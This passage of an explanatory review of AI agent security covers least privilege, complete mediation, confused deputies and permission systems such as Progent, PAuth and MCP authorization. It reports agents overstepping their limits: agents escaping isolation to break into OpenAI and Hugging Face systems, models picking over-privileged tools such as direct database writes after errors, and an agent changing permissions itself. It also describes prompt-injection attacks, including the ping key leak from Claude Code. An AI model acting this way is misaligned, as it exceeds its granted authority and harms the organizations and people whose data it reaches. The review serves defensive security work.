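A rule enforced in the kernel can also fail to identify what a program is doing. For example, a rule that matches the program *git*, which programmers use to commit code, does not catch a different program that commits code.

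### Models that resist injection

The objection to the fourth premise is that newer models, such as the cautious Claude Haiku 4.5 agent in *Render Before Reading*, are harder to steer with hostile text. If a model never obeyed such text, one of the main reasons to distrust its decisions would disappear, and the model has more information about the task than any other layer.

A low rate of success may still be too high when the attacker can try again. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent is tolerable for the quality of a text but not for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

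1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends 100 invitations has a 63% chance of at least one success. Training that cuts *p* to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but sending 1,000 invitations brings it back to 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A text that failed once will often fail again, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts. The adaptive attacks that Ma and colleagues ran against a filter show how much this learning can help. A model's score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor estimate of *p* against a determined attacker.

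*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture rests on the long record of broken defences, but that record cannot rule out a better defence. The paper covers the same eleven attacks as Christodorescu and colleagues, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

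Even if an agent resisted injection, its own conduct would still be a problem. The paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI ran agents with reduced model safeguards in internal evaluations. The agents got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is also a reason not to rely on a sandbox alone.

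### Whether one layer could be enough

The fifth step does not quite follow from the others, because an engineer could ask why the orchestrator shouldn't enforce every restriction. The orchestrator has a record of the task, and it is ordinary software, so instructions in an invitation can't change its decisions, provided that no model makes them.

The main reason is that an agent may reach files and networks by routes that the orchestrator does not control, as with the hidden steps in Zheng and colleagues' test. The argument depends on this premise, which holds for some agents more than others. A coding agent has a great many routes because it can write and run programs. If an assistant has only three simple tools and cannot run code, a well-designed orchestrator could check every route. The mail server should still apply its own permissions in case the orchestrator has a bug, but complex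 controls between the two would add little.

Extra layers also take time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check against a fixed table takes microseconds, while reasoning about the task, the source of each argument and the chain of permissions may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, this would add ten seconds to a session with 100 tool calls. Fixed rules add much less delay, even when enforced in the kernel. ActPlane slowed a coding agent's recorded work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and no workload in the tests slowed by more than 8.4%. By comparison, each model turn took two to ten seconds.

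One remedy is to give calls known to be harmless a quick check and send the rest to a slower one. Surapani and colleagues point out that an attacker could overwhelm the slower check by provoking many borderline calls.

False denials may be a larger cost. Suppose each layer wrongly refuses a fraction *f* of legitimate calls, independently of the other layers. A task with *n* calls then gets through *k* layers without a false denial with probability:

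(1 − *f*)ᵏⁿ

Here are some invented cases in which *f* is 1%:

| Task | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, with 3 tool calls | 97% | 91% |
| A longer task, with 20 tool calls | 82% | 55% |

The loss would be smaller if the layers tended to wrongly deny the same requests, but such layers may also miss the same attacks, in which case the extra ones give little protection. Published figures for real systems would help, but Surapani and colleagues say studies almost always leave out the rate of false denials.

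An engineer can avoid much of this loss by giving the layers different rules. If no assistant in the company needs to send salary records outside, the mail server can block such messages with almost no effect on legitimate work. The orchestrator should determine who receives this week's summary, because a mail server rule strict enough to do so would also block other people's mail. Tran and colleagues propose a similar division, in which a classifier sends clear-cut requests to fixed rules and those that depend on purpose or context to a slower check.

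### Complete mediation

Security researchers argued for checks at a low layer long before AI agents existed. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access against the rules and allows or refuses it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included the requirement to check every access in their 1975 list of security principles and called it complete mediation.

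*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies both ideas to agents and treats the model as an untrusted component. The monitor must check every relevant action before it happens, and the agent must be unable to alter or bypass the monitor. The monitor should also be small, so that an attacker has less to exploit. It can consist of several enforcement points if together they cover every route the agent could take.

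Covering every route is difficult. The paper describes an attack on Claude Code in which text hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and run *ping*, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*. Before contacting the other computer, *ping* looks up its name on the internet, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

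A route can also have several stages, each needing its own permission. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from company records. It may have permission to read a record but not to give it to an outside processing service, share the draft with another agent or send the result to a client. A check made when the agent first proposes a message can also go out of date, because the user may withdraw approval while the message is waiting in a queue.

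Even complete mediation does not guarantee a correct decision. Surapani and colleagues found that every call on Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in the cloud, goes through Amazon's permission system. That system evaluates the action and the resource, but the agent's credential does not identify the task or the person who requested it. In Task A, such a system would check both emails and approve both if the agent's role allowed it to send outside mail.

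### The end-to-end argument

A principle from network engineering favours the higher layers. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that a network cannot provide a function on its own if the function needs knowledge held by the applications at each end of a connection to work completely and correctly. They added that a partial version in the network may improve performance.

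Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each piece of data as it travels, but faults in a disk, memory or software can also damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back and compute its checksum, a short number derived from the whole file. The program sends this checksum to the sending computer, which compares it with the checksum of the original. With this check in place, a more reliable network reduces repeat attempts but doesn't make the result more correct.

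Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happened at MIT when programmers relied on the lower layer. The network checked data on each link between gateways, so the programmers assumed it was reliable. But nothing checked the data inside the gateways, and one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

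Software also needs the application's knowledge to judge whether an access suits a task. By analogy, the end-to-end argument would place the decision near the agent and treat lower checks as useful but incomplete. The analogy fails on trust, because a program that copies a file can normally be trusted to report an error, while an agent that has obeyed a hostile invitation may be the source of the problem. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors stresses trust as a criterion for choosing where to put a function.

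Tran and colleagues apply the end-to-end argument to agents and reach the opposite conclusion from the simple analogy. They ask whether the endpoint can do the whole job. An agent that an attacker can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so they place the control outside it, in a small program that intercepts everything the agent sends. They claim that this program can do the whole job, which seems too strong. By their own account, fixed rules cannot determine whether a message reveals too much to an approved recipient. Their design handles such cases with a check of context and purpose, for which the administrator approves certain models, so the final decision may again depend on a model's judgement. They offer a reference design but no experiment, so nobody yet knows how often that judgement would be right.

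In their 1984 paper, Saltzer and colleagues argue that applications should encrypt their own messages, because only then can each application manage its keys and check who sent a message. But they accept that the network may also need to encrypt all traffic automatically, in case a misbehaving program at an endpoint deliberately sends out information it should keep private. They treat these as separate requirements that no single mechanism can meet.

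## Granting only the permissions a task needs

Least privilege means granting a program only the permissions it needs. For a fixed program, an administrator can mostly identify these by reading the code. A program that copies a folder to a backup server every night has to read that folder and write to that server, and the administrator can grant exactly those permissions before the first run. An agent has no fixed list of steps. The administrator grants its permissions before the worker types a request, and in Task B even the request doesn't determine what the agent will have to do.

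Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent's flexibility tempts developers to give it a long list of tools and broad credentials at the start. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Progent* that no single set of permissions works well, because one broad enough for every task is too loose to stop attacks and one that fits a single task is too narrow for the others. An agent needs permission to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but when the user only wants a summary of unread messages, the same permission gives an attacker a way to get data out.

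### Tools, calls, arguments and returned data

Least privilege can apply to more than the list of tools. Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels, including the authority that an agent passes to other agents. Four of them concern a single agent, and in Task A they would work like this:

- **Visible tools:** The orchestrator tells the model about the calendar, the staff directory and the mail tool. It leaves out the salary database and refuses any call to a tool it has left out.
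- **Each call:** The orchestrator blocks the mail tool until the agent has read the calendar and looked up the manager.
- **Arguments:** The calendar tool accepts only this week's dates, and the mail tool accepts only the manager's address.
- **Returned data:** The calendar tool returns titles, times and names but leaves out the descriptions.

The fourth restriction would hide descriptions from the model, including the one that contains the outsider's attack. But the agendas are in the descriptions too, so the manager would get little more than a list of meeting titles. The other three restrictions would remove nothing that Task A needs.

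Hiding tools is the simplest of the four, but it is too blunt to use alone. Task A needs the mail tool, so the orchestrator has to show it, and only a check on the recipient can then distinguish an email to the manager from one to the outsider. Shi and colleagues compared their system with a defence in which a model picks the necessary tools before the run and the software removes the rest. That defence lost more utility and let more attacks through than their system did. They attribute this to the defence ignoring the tools' arguments, so that it either removes a tool the task needs or leaves the whole tool open to the attacker.

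### Rules that people write in advance

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. A rule for Task A might look like this:

```
allow send_email when to == MANAGER_ADDRESS
```

The check takes four steps:

1. Collect the rules for the tool that the agent has called.
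2. Test the "forbid" rules first, and block the call if the conditions of any one hold.
3. Test the "allow" rules, and run the call if the conditions of any one hold.
4. Block the call if no rule applies.

After a block, Progent by default sends the agent the reason and tells it to continue with the user's task.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to data instead of tools. An application arranges its data in a tree, such as years, months and days for a calendar, and a permission pairs a branch of the tree with an action:

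```
read  Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)
```

When the agent tries to access data, the application works out which permissions it needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions that the user has granted, one at a time, and allows the access only if nothing remains. If a task needs the calendar from Monday to Friday and the user has granted Monday to Thursday, Friday remains and AC4A refuses the request. The same permission applies whether the agent calls the calendar's programming interface or opens the calendar in a browser. A permission can still reveal more than the user intended. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that may read only this week's calendar but sees that a meeting repeats weekly, and so learns about next week too.

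The AC4A paper demonstrates its system on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These demonstrations show that the system can work with real services, but they cannot show what share of attacks it would stop or what share of tasks it would cause to fail.

The best figure for handwritten rules comes from Progent, which Shi and colleagues tested on Agent Security Bench, a set of ten simulated agent settings with injections in the tool results. Attacks succeeded in 70.3% of cases without a defence, 3.9% with rules written by a language model, and none with rules written by people. Utility with the model's rules stayed close to that of the undefended agent. Most of the attacks that got past the model's rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. People writing rules by hand could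 add information the model lacked about which tools to trust.

A result of zero also depends on the rules being right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that an error in a policy may create a vulnerability or break a function. Writing rules by hand makes sense for an agent that does the same job every day, but an office assistant gets a different request each time, and nobody can write rules for all of them beforehand.

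### Permissions derived from the request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's request as the permission. OAuth is the standard websites use to let other programs act for a user. With OAuth, a bank can ask the user whether an agent may make transfers, but approval covers any amount and any recipient. The proposed replacement, PAuth, limits the agent to the specific transfer the request implies.

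In their main example, the user wants a quarter of a Citi credit card balance paid from a Chase account, but only if the balance is above $1,000. PAuth handles the request as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent cannot change it, and both companies receive a copy.
2. A language model at each company translates the request into a short program. This model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools but no outside data, so an injection cannot reach it.
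3. Ordinary code works out from the program which calls the company should expect, with a formula for each argument.
4. The agent carries out the task however it likes. Each company signs the results it returns, so that the other can check where a number came from.
5. When a call arrives, the company compares it with the formula. It runs a call that matches and asks the user about any other.

In simplified form, the rule at Chase is:

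```
transfer(from: user's Chase account, to: Citi card, amount: balance / 4)
only if balance > 1000
where balance is the number that Citi signed
```

If Citi reports a balance of $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to the card. It asks the user about a $301 payment, or a $300 payment to anyone else.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of them adapted from AgentDojo. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so they sent 634 hostile calls directly instead of trying to trick an agent into making them. These calls changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. The researchers also replayed the correct calls for each task to see which ones PAuth would accept.

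| Wording of the tasks | Tasks accepted without asking the user | Hostile calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Rewritten to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

OAuth-style permissions let through every hostile call that changed only the arguments, so PAuth's protection is much stronger. However, the perfect score in the second row depends on rewriting the tasks. For example, one original task asks the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, and the rewritten version adds that the new rent is 1,200, which somebody has to find out first. The figures also capture only part of utility, because they measure whether PAuth accepts the right calls, and a real agent might not make those calls.

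PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved reads the whole request. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since a service cannot check an agent's actions against a task it has not seen.

In Task A, PAuth could restrict the recipient to the address the staff directory returns for the manager. The text of the email is harder to restrict because PAuth represents anything a language model writes with a placeholder that matches no actual value. Under the published rules, the mail server would therefore need the worker's approval to send the summary. This adds one approval but gives the worker a chance to read the summary before it goes out.

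### Why the request is not enough for Task B

The request in Task B implies only one definite call, reading the list. PAuth would have to use its placeholder for everything after that, so the worker would get a question about the room booking, another about the invoice, and so on. Some of AgentDojo's original tasks also tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In the test, PAuth prompted the user about tasks like these.

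No cleverer translation of the request would help. Suppose that for each state *d* of the stored data there is one set *N*(*d*) of calls that the task needs. A set of permissions *G*, fixed before the agent reads anything, avoids every false denial only if it contains all the calls the task could ever need:

⋃ *N*(*d*) ⊆ *G*

It avoids every unnecessary permission only if it contains nothing beyond the calls the task always needs:

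*G* ⊆ ⋂ *N*(*d*)

Both can hold only if the task needs the same calls whatever the data contain. Task A comes close, provided that a rule can refer to "the address the directory returns". The only calls Task B always needs are those that read the list, but it might need nearly any call the assistant can make.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent read the file first, rewrite the request with the details filled in and highlighted, and ask the user to sign the new version. For Task B, the worker would then approve the whole list at once, including any hostile item they overlooked. The single question that Kolluri and colleagues describe has the same problem.

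### Permissions that change at each step

The other option is to change the permissions as the agent learns more. In its full form, Progent does this with a language model that writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose new ones after each tool result. In Shi and colleagues' example, which is very similar to Task B, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". At first, the agent may only search for that email.

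| What the agent has just done | Change to the rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Add the tools for reading mail, finding the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| Found the user's Slack name | Allow posts to that name only | Narrowing |
| Read recent mail, including an injection that asks for the inbox | Add the tool for sending email | Expansion |

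An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the old rules with the new. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent accepts new rules *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval. The solver can therefore guarantee that permissions never grow unnoticed, even if an injection has manipulated the model that writes the rules. But it classifies the first and third changes the same way, so someone else has to decide which one the user wants and which one the attacker wants.

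Shi and colleagues tried several ways to make that choice on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both as the agent and as the writer of the rules:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First rules only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| All expansions approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The paper plots utility in charts and describes it as maintained, with higher utility when the rules could change than when they stayed fixed. Of the automatic options, the one that rejected every expansion of permissions had the lowest attack success rate.

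The 1.0% is the paper's main result. With automatic approval, every expansion goes through, so the solver's guarantee has no effect. The protection came from the model that wrote the rules, which rarely added what the attacker wanted. Part of the reason may be that Progent makes the model decide whether to reconsider the rules before it sees the tool's result. Attacks aimed at the rule updates raised the success rate only slightly. This is good evidence about GPT-4o's judgement on one benchmark, but not about the deterministic protection that the solver could provide. The 0% result depends on a reviewer always rejecting a malicious address, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that reviewers are less reliable than that.

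Only 6% of the changes expanded permissions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. That figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because most of AgentDojo's tasks resemble Task A. An assistant that mostly handles to-do lists would need new permissions far more often.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, narrow the visible tools at each step without asking a model to write rules. A developer describes each tool by the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its risk, and any facts that would authorize its use. The software then repeats three steps until it reaches the goal:

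1. List the facts established so far.
2. Find the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads from those facts to the goal.
3. Show the model the next tool in the chain, but hide a risky tool until the facts that authorize it are on the list.

With a cost of 1 for each tool, the score of a chain is:

score = number of tools + *λ* × total risk

A read-only tool has a risk of 0, a tool that makes reversible changes has a risk of 1, and a tool that takes irreversible or outward actions has a risk of 4. The operator sets *λ* according to how cautious the agent should be. At the default of 2, three read-only steps score 3 and a single irreversible step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses the longer, safer chain.

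Every chain that completes Task A sends mail, so the protection there comes from the third step. The paper's sample rule hides the mail tool until the fact "recipient confirmed" is on the list. Only a trusted component, such as user confirmation, may add that fact, so a tool that copies text from outside may not.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark and checked the pattern with seven models. They report that it never showed a high-risk tool without authorization and that injections never triggered a hidden tool, while the agents still completed tasks that needed authorization. The defence collapsed when they let an injection forge the authorizing fact. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible. In Task A, the outsider's text could still cause the model to mail the summary to the wrong address, although the salary database would stay hidden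 because no chain to the goal includes it. The difficulty in Task B is that the software needs a goal to plan towards, and that goal is in the list.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a related system called AgenTRIM checks the tools' interfaces before the agent runs and then filters the tools at each step.

### Agents that choose more power than they need

Even within the permissions these systems grant, the model can often choose among several tools that would do the same job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents pick the least powerful tool that works. They built 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three broader ones, and had both models and people check that any of the six could finish the job alone. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The standard tools go through the personnel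 system, with its checks and logs, while one of the broader tools writes directly to the database.

The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent then has five turns to try again, switch to another standard tool, use a broad tool, or stop. Yang and colleagues count a violation if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried every standard tool.

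Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%, and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 2.6%. Most violations followed a failure. GPT-5.2, for example, chose a broad tool first in only five scenarios, but it chose a broad tool after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35.

The count leaves out agents that try all three standard tools once and then use a broad one, although a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and counted those cases too. They also tested two kinds of guidance: Yang and colleagues' instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry at the same level after a failure, and a label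 on each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In the table, "early" is the original count, and "with guidance" means with both the instruction and the labels.

| Model | Broad tool used early | Broad tool used at any point | At any point, with guidance | Finished without a broad tool | Finished without one, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
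| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Kimi used a broad tool in seven of the eight scenarios, usually after one round of the standard tools, although the original count makes it look fairly restrained. Labels alone mostly delayed this. The instruction did more to prevent it, probably because it advises the agent to retry.

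Restraint can also make a model less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each standard tool once, got three errors, and stopped to report the failure. That is much safer than overwriting a database, but the requested change to the employee's manager doesn't get made. With no guidance, the model finished 19.9% of the tasks by any means, and the instruction alone raised this to 32.0%.

Training reduced violations only when it specifically taught models to prefer weaker tools. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after general safety training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with far fewer harmful requests afterward, but its violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained other models to prefer weaker tools. The violation rate of one of these, Qwen3-8B, fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general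 tests barely changed.

Even with the best of these measures, many models still use power they don't need in a large share of cases. An ordinary outage is enough to cause this, without an attacker. Newer models may do better, but Parkinson and colleagues used the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to draft their labels and did not test it as an agent. An employer who leaves a broad tool available is still relying on the model's restraint, which differs greatly between models and weakens when something goes wrong. Where a narrow tool can do the job, removing the broad one ensures that no model can use it.

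### What it costs to remove a permission

Least privilege by definition removes only permissions that a task doesn't need, so it shouldn't make a system less useful when those needs are known in advance. The PAuth test supports this. When the request contained every detail, PAuth stopped all the hostile calls and never had to ask the user about a legitimate one. With the original wording, it stopped the same hostile calls but had to ask about 29 of the 100 tasks. When a task's needs aren't known in advance, users have to approve some legitimate calls, which are wrongly denied if the users are away.

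In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, removing all the broad tools also seems to have no downside, because every standard tool works on the second call. If the personnel system were down all day, though, direct access to the database might be the only way to finish the task, and removing it would block legitimate work.

Rarely used permissions are the hardest to judge. Suppose the to-do list contains an invoice in 4% of runs. Removing the payment tool spoils those runs and protects the other 96%. If ten such tools each serve a different 4% of runs, removing all ten spoils 40%. An employer who judged each tool separately could remove all ten without noticing the total.

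Iyer and Babu propose two measures that would reveal such losses. One is how often the agent can see the next tool the task needs, and the other is how often a task fails because the software never showed the agent a tool it could properly have used.

Restricting permissions can also make an agent more useful when it is under attack. Shi and colleagues found that agents under attack completed more of their users' tasks with Progent than without it. An undefended agent that obeys an injection may abandon its task, while an agent whose action is blocked gets a message directing it back to the user's request. For the invoice that turns up in 4% of runs, an employer can also keep the payment tool and require approval for each use, which adds one approval request in those runs and none in the rest.

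## Whose authority an agent acts with

When the assistant in Task A opens the calendar, the calendar service must apply the worker's permissions, the assistant's own, or only those that both the worker and the task allow. The choice matters even if every list of permissions is correct, because a program that acts for other people can use its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

### The confused deputy

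The term "confused deputy", which David C applies to language models, comes from operating systems. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company gave it permission to write to files in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records.

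Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. One user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the directory containing that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with proper access might want it there. Refusing to touch the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Each new permission at Tymshare opened holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke working ones. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

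Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, so typing the file's name would have no effect. Hardy worked for a company that built a capability-based operating system, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on that product.

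Suppose a company gives all its staff one shared assistant. The assistant has a service account (an account that belongs to a program), which can read the salary database because the payroll team needs that access. A junior employee asks what the sales director earns. The database confirms that the service account has permission and returns the figure, which the assistant passes on. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) describes this as a general problem with shared agents, which can do things their users have no permission to do.

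An agent can try to exceed its authority even when no attacker or hostile document is involved. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an agent whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

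### Three arrangements in Task A

An agent could act with all the user's permissions, with the permissions of its own account, or with only those of the user's permissions that the task needs.

The table compares these for two users, a payroll clerk who may read salary records and a junior employee who may not. It assumes that the model obeys the hostile invitation and that nothing else stops the attack.

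| The agent acts with | Summary reaches the manager | Theft when the clerk runs Task A | Theft when the junior employee runs Task A | Junior employee asks for a salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the user's permissions | Yes | Succeeds | Fails | Refused |
| A broad account of its own | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Answered |
| Only what the user and the task allow | Yes | Fails | Fails | Refused |

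Inheriting the user's permissions solves the junior employee's case, because the database applies the same rule to the assistant as to the person. It also suits Task B, since the assistant can do whatever the worker could do and nobody has to predict the items on the list. But it does not solve the clerk's case, because the assistant uses the clerk's right to the salary records on behalf of an outsider who has no such right. This makes the assistant a confused deputy with only one source of authority. Capabilities would not help either if the clerk had given all of them to the assistant.

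An agent with its own account can work when no user is present, for example to prepare a report overnight. The account could have less access than the one in the table. If it could read calendars and write to colleagues but not open the salary database, the theft would fail for both users, though the clerk could no longer ask the assistant about salaries. If the whole company shared the assistant, even this account would have to read everybody's calendar, so the junior employee could ask about the director's private appointments. PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* points out that a shared account forces a choice between limiting access to what every user may see and letting some users see too much.

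The intersection gives the best results in the table, and the clerk's own salary questions still work because the clerk's permissions and the task's both cover them. The first drawback is that something has to work out *T*, which is easy for Task A but impossible for Task B until the agent has read the list.

The second drawback is that some useful programs need authority that their users lack. Tymshare's compiler had to write to the statistics file no matter who ran it, and a strict intersection of its permissions with the user's would have stopped it. Similarly, an assistant that finds a free hour for six people must consult calendars that its user isn't allowed to open. A company can still support this by giving the extra authority to a narrow tool that reads the calendars and returns only the free hours. The assistant then never holds the broader permission, although it can still reveal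 when people are busy.

Biometric Update illustrates the intersection with an example. Emily, an employee, asks for permission to view a dashboard. The system takes her identity from her sign-in, checks that she may request this access, and shows her exactly what the agent will submit. After she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The authority expires if the agent doesn't use it. If the reply gets lost and the agent resends the same request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard needs a new confirmation. The agent must not be able to press the confirm button itself, so riskier requests should require something it cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.

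### The dispute over inheritance

In 2026, companies and officials disagreed about whether agents should inherit their users' permissions. The argument for inheritance is mainly convenience. PromptQL, which sells an assistant that inherits permissions, argues that a company can use its existing permissions without a second system for agents. When an employee changes jobs or leaves, the agent's access changes too. In a shared conversation, PromptQL's agent acts with the permissions of whoever is instructing it, so two colleagues can get different answers to the same question. The Hacker News considers personal agents with inherited access the easiest kind to govern. It warns that shared agents gain permissions as their work expands and keep them after the people responsible have moved on.

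The opposing view is that an agent deserves less trust than the person using it. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, argues that agents complete tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. MeriTalk (2026) reported a similar view from Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, who told a Washington conference, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles". Rojas also doubted that agencies had the staff to keep a person involved at every step, so narrow privileges would have to replace some of the human approval. An official from Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted a person always involved.

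Some of the dispute is about identity, which is separate from how much an agent may do. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026), NIST warned in August that people were letting agents use existing accounts because it was easy. The logs then show the employee's credentials but may not show whether the employee or the agent chose an action. Snowflake's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) sums up the alternative as "delegation, not impersonation".

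A company can make its logs distinguish an agent's actions from its user's and still let the agent do everything the user can. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard that Biometric Update recommends, lets an agent act for a user under its own name and records both identities. PromptQL's objection to a second permission system therefore doesn't rule out giving each agent a separate identity.

The remaining disagreement is about how much of the user's authority the agent should receive. The opponents of full inheritance have the better argument, at least for users with wide access. Yang and colleagues found that many models choose broader tools than they need after an ordinary error, which a careful employee with the same permissions might not do. Full inheritance exposes little if the user is a junior employee with few permissions, but an administrator's agent would expose most of the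 company through permissions it rarely needs. Snowflake's *Your AI agent is a nobody. And that’s a problem* gives the example of a finance executive whose agent gets limited, temporary access instead of a copy of the executive's permissions.

### Tokens, expiry and attenuation

A company can grant limited access with a scoped token, which lists permissions, called scopes, such as `calendar:read`. The token can also specify the one server that should accept it and when it expires.

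Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token and how long an agent can keep acting after its task ends. If a task takes one minute, a token that lasts ten minutes leaves nine for misuse, while one that lasts 90 days leaves almost all 90. The drawback is that a long task may outlive its token. OAuth handles this with refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again, but some of the risk remains because the program can keep renewing its access.

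In a survey by the security vendor Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organizations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who authorized it. The figures are self-reported, and Delinea has an interest in them because it sells products that control access. Help Net Security, which covered the survey in *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, adds that some companies can cancel a credential immediately but need longer to end the session in which the agent is using it.

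Attenuation is the rule that each hand-over of authority may only narrow it. If *S*₀ is the set of permissions that the user gives the first agent, and each agent passes a set to the next, then:

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

In Task A, the worker might give the main agent permission to read this week's calendar and write to the manager. The main agent could ask a second agent to write the summary and pass on only the permission to read the calendar. A second agent misled by the invitation could then spoil the summary but could not send mail or look up a salary. However, an agent near the end of the chain may lack a permission it needs and have to go back to ask for it.

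The rule applies to each hand-over separately, but one agent can receive permissions from several hand-overs. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation between agents can branch and merge. Suppose one agent passes on its permission to read salaries and another passes on its permission to write to outside addresses. Each passes on only part of its authority, but an agent that receives both permissions can carry out the theft. A company that relies on attenuation therefore also has to limit which permissions one agent can hold together.

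### Asking for more permission in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. In MCP, a client is the part of the agent's software that makes requests, and a server offers the tools. Under the rules in MCP's *Authorization* (2026), published in July, clients should start with few permissions and ask for more when a server refuses a call.

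Suppose one server offers both the calendar and the mail tool. Task A would run like this:

1. The client asks for the calendar without a token. The server refuses and names the scope it needs, `calendar:read`.
2. The client sends the worker to an authorization server, which asks for consent and issues a token with that scope.
3. The agent reads the calendar and then tries to send the summary. The server refuses again, with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope `mail:send`.
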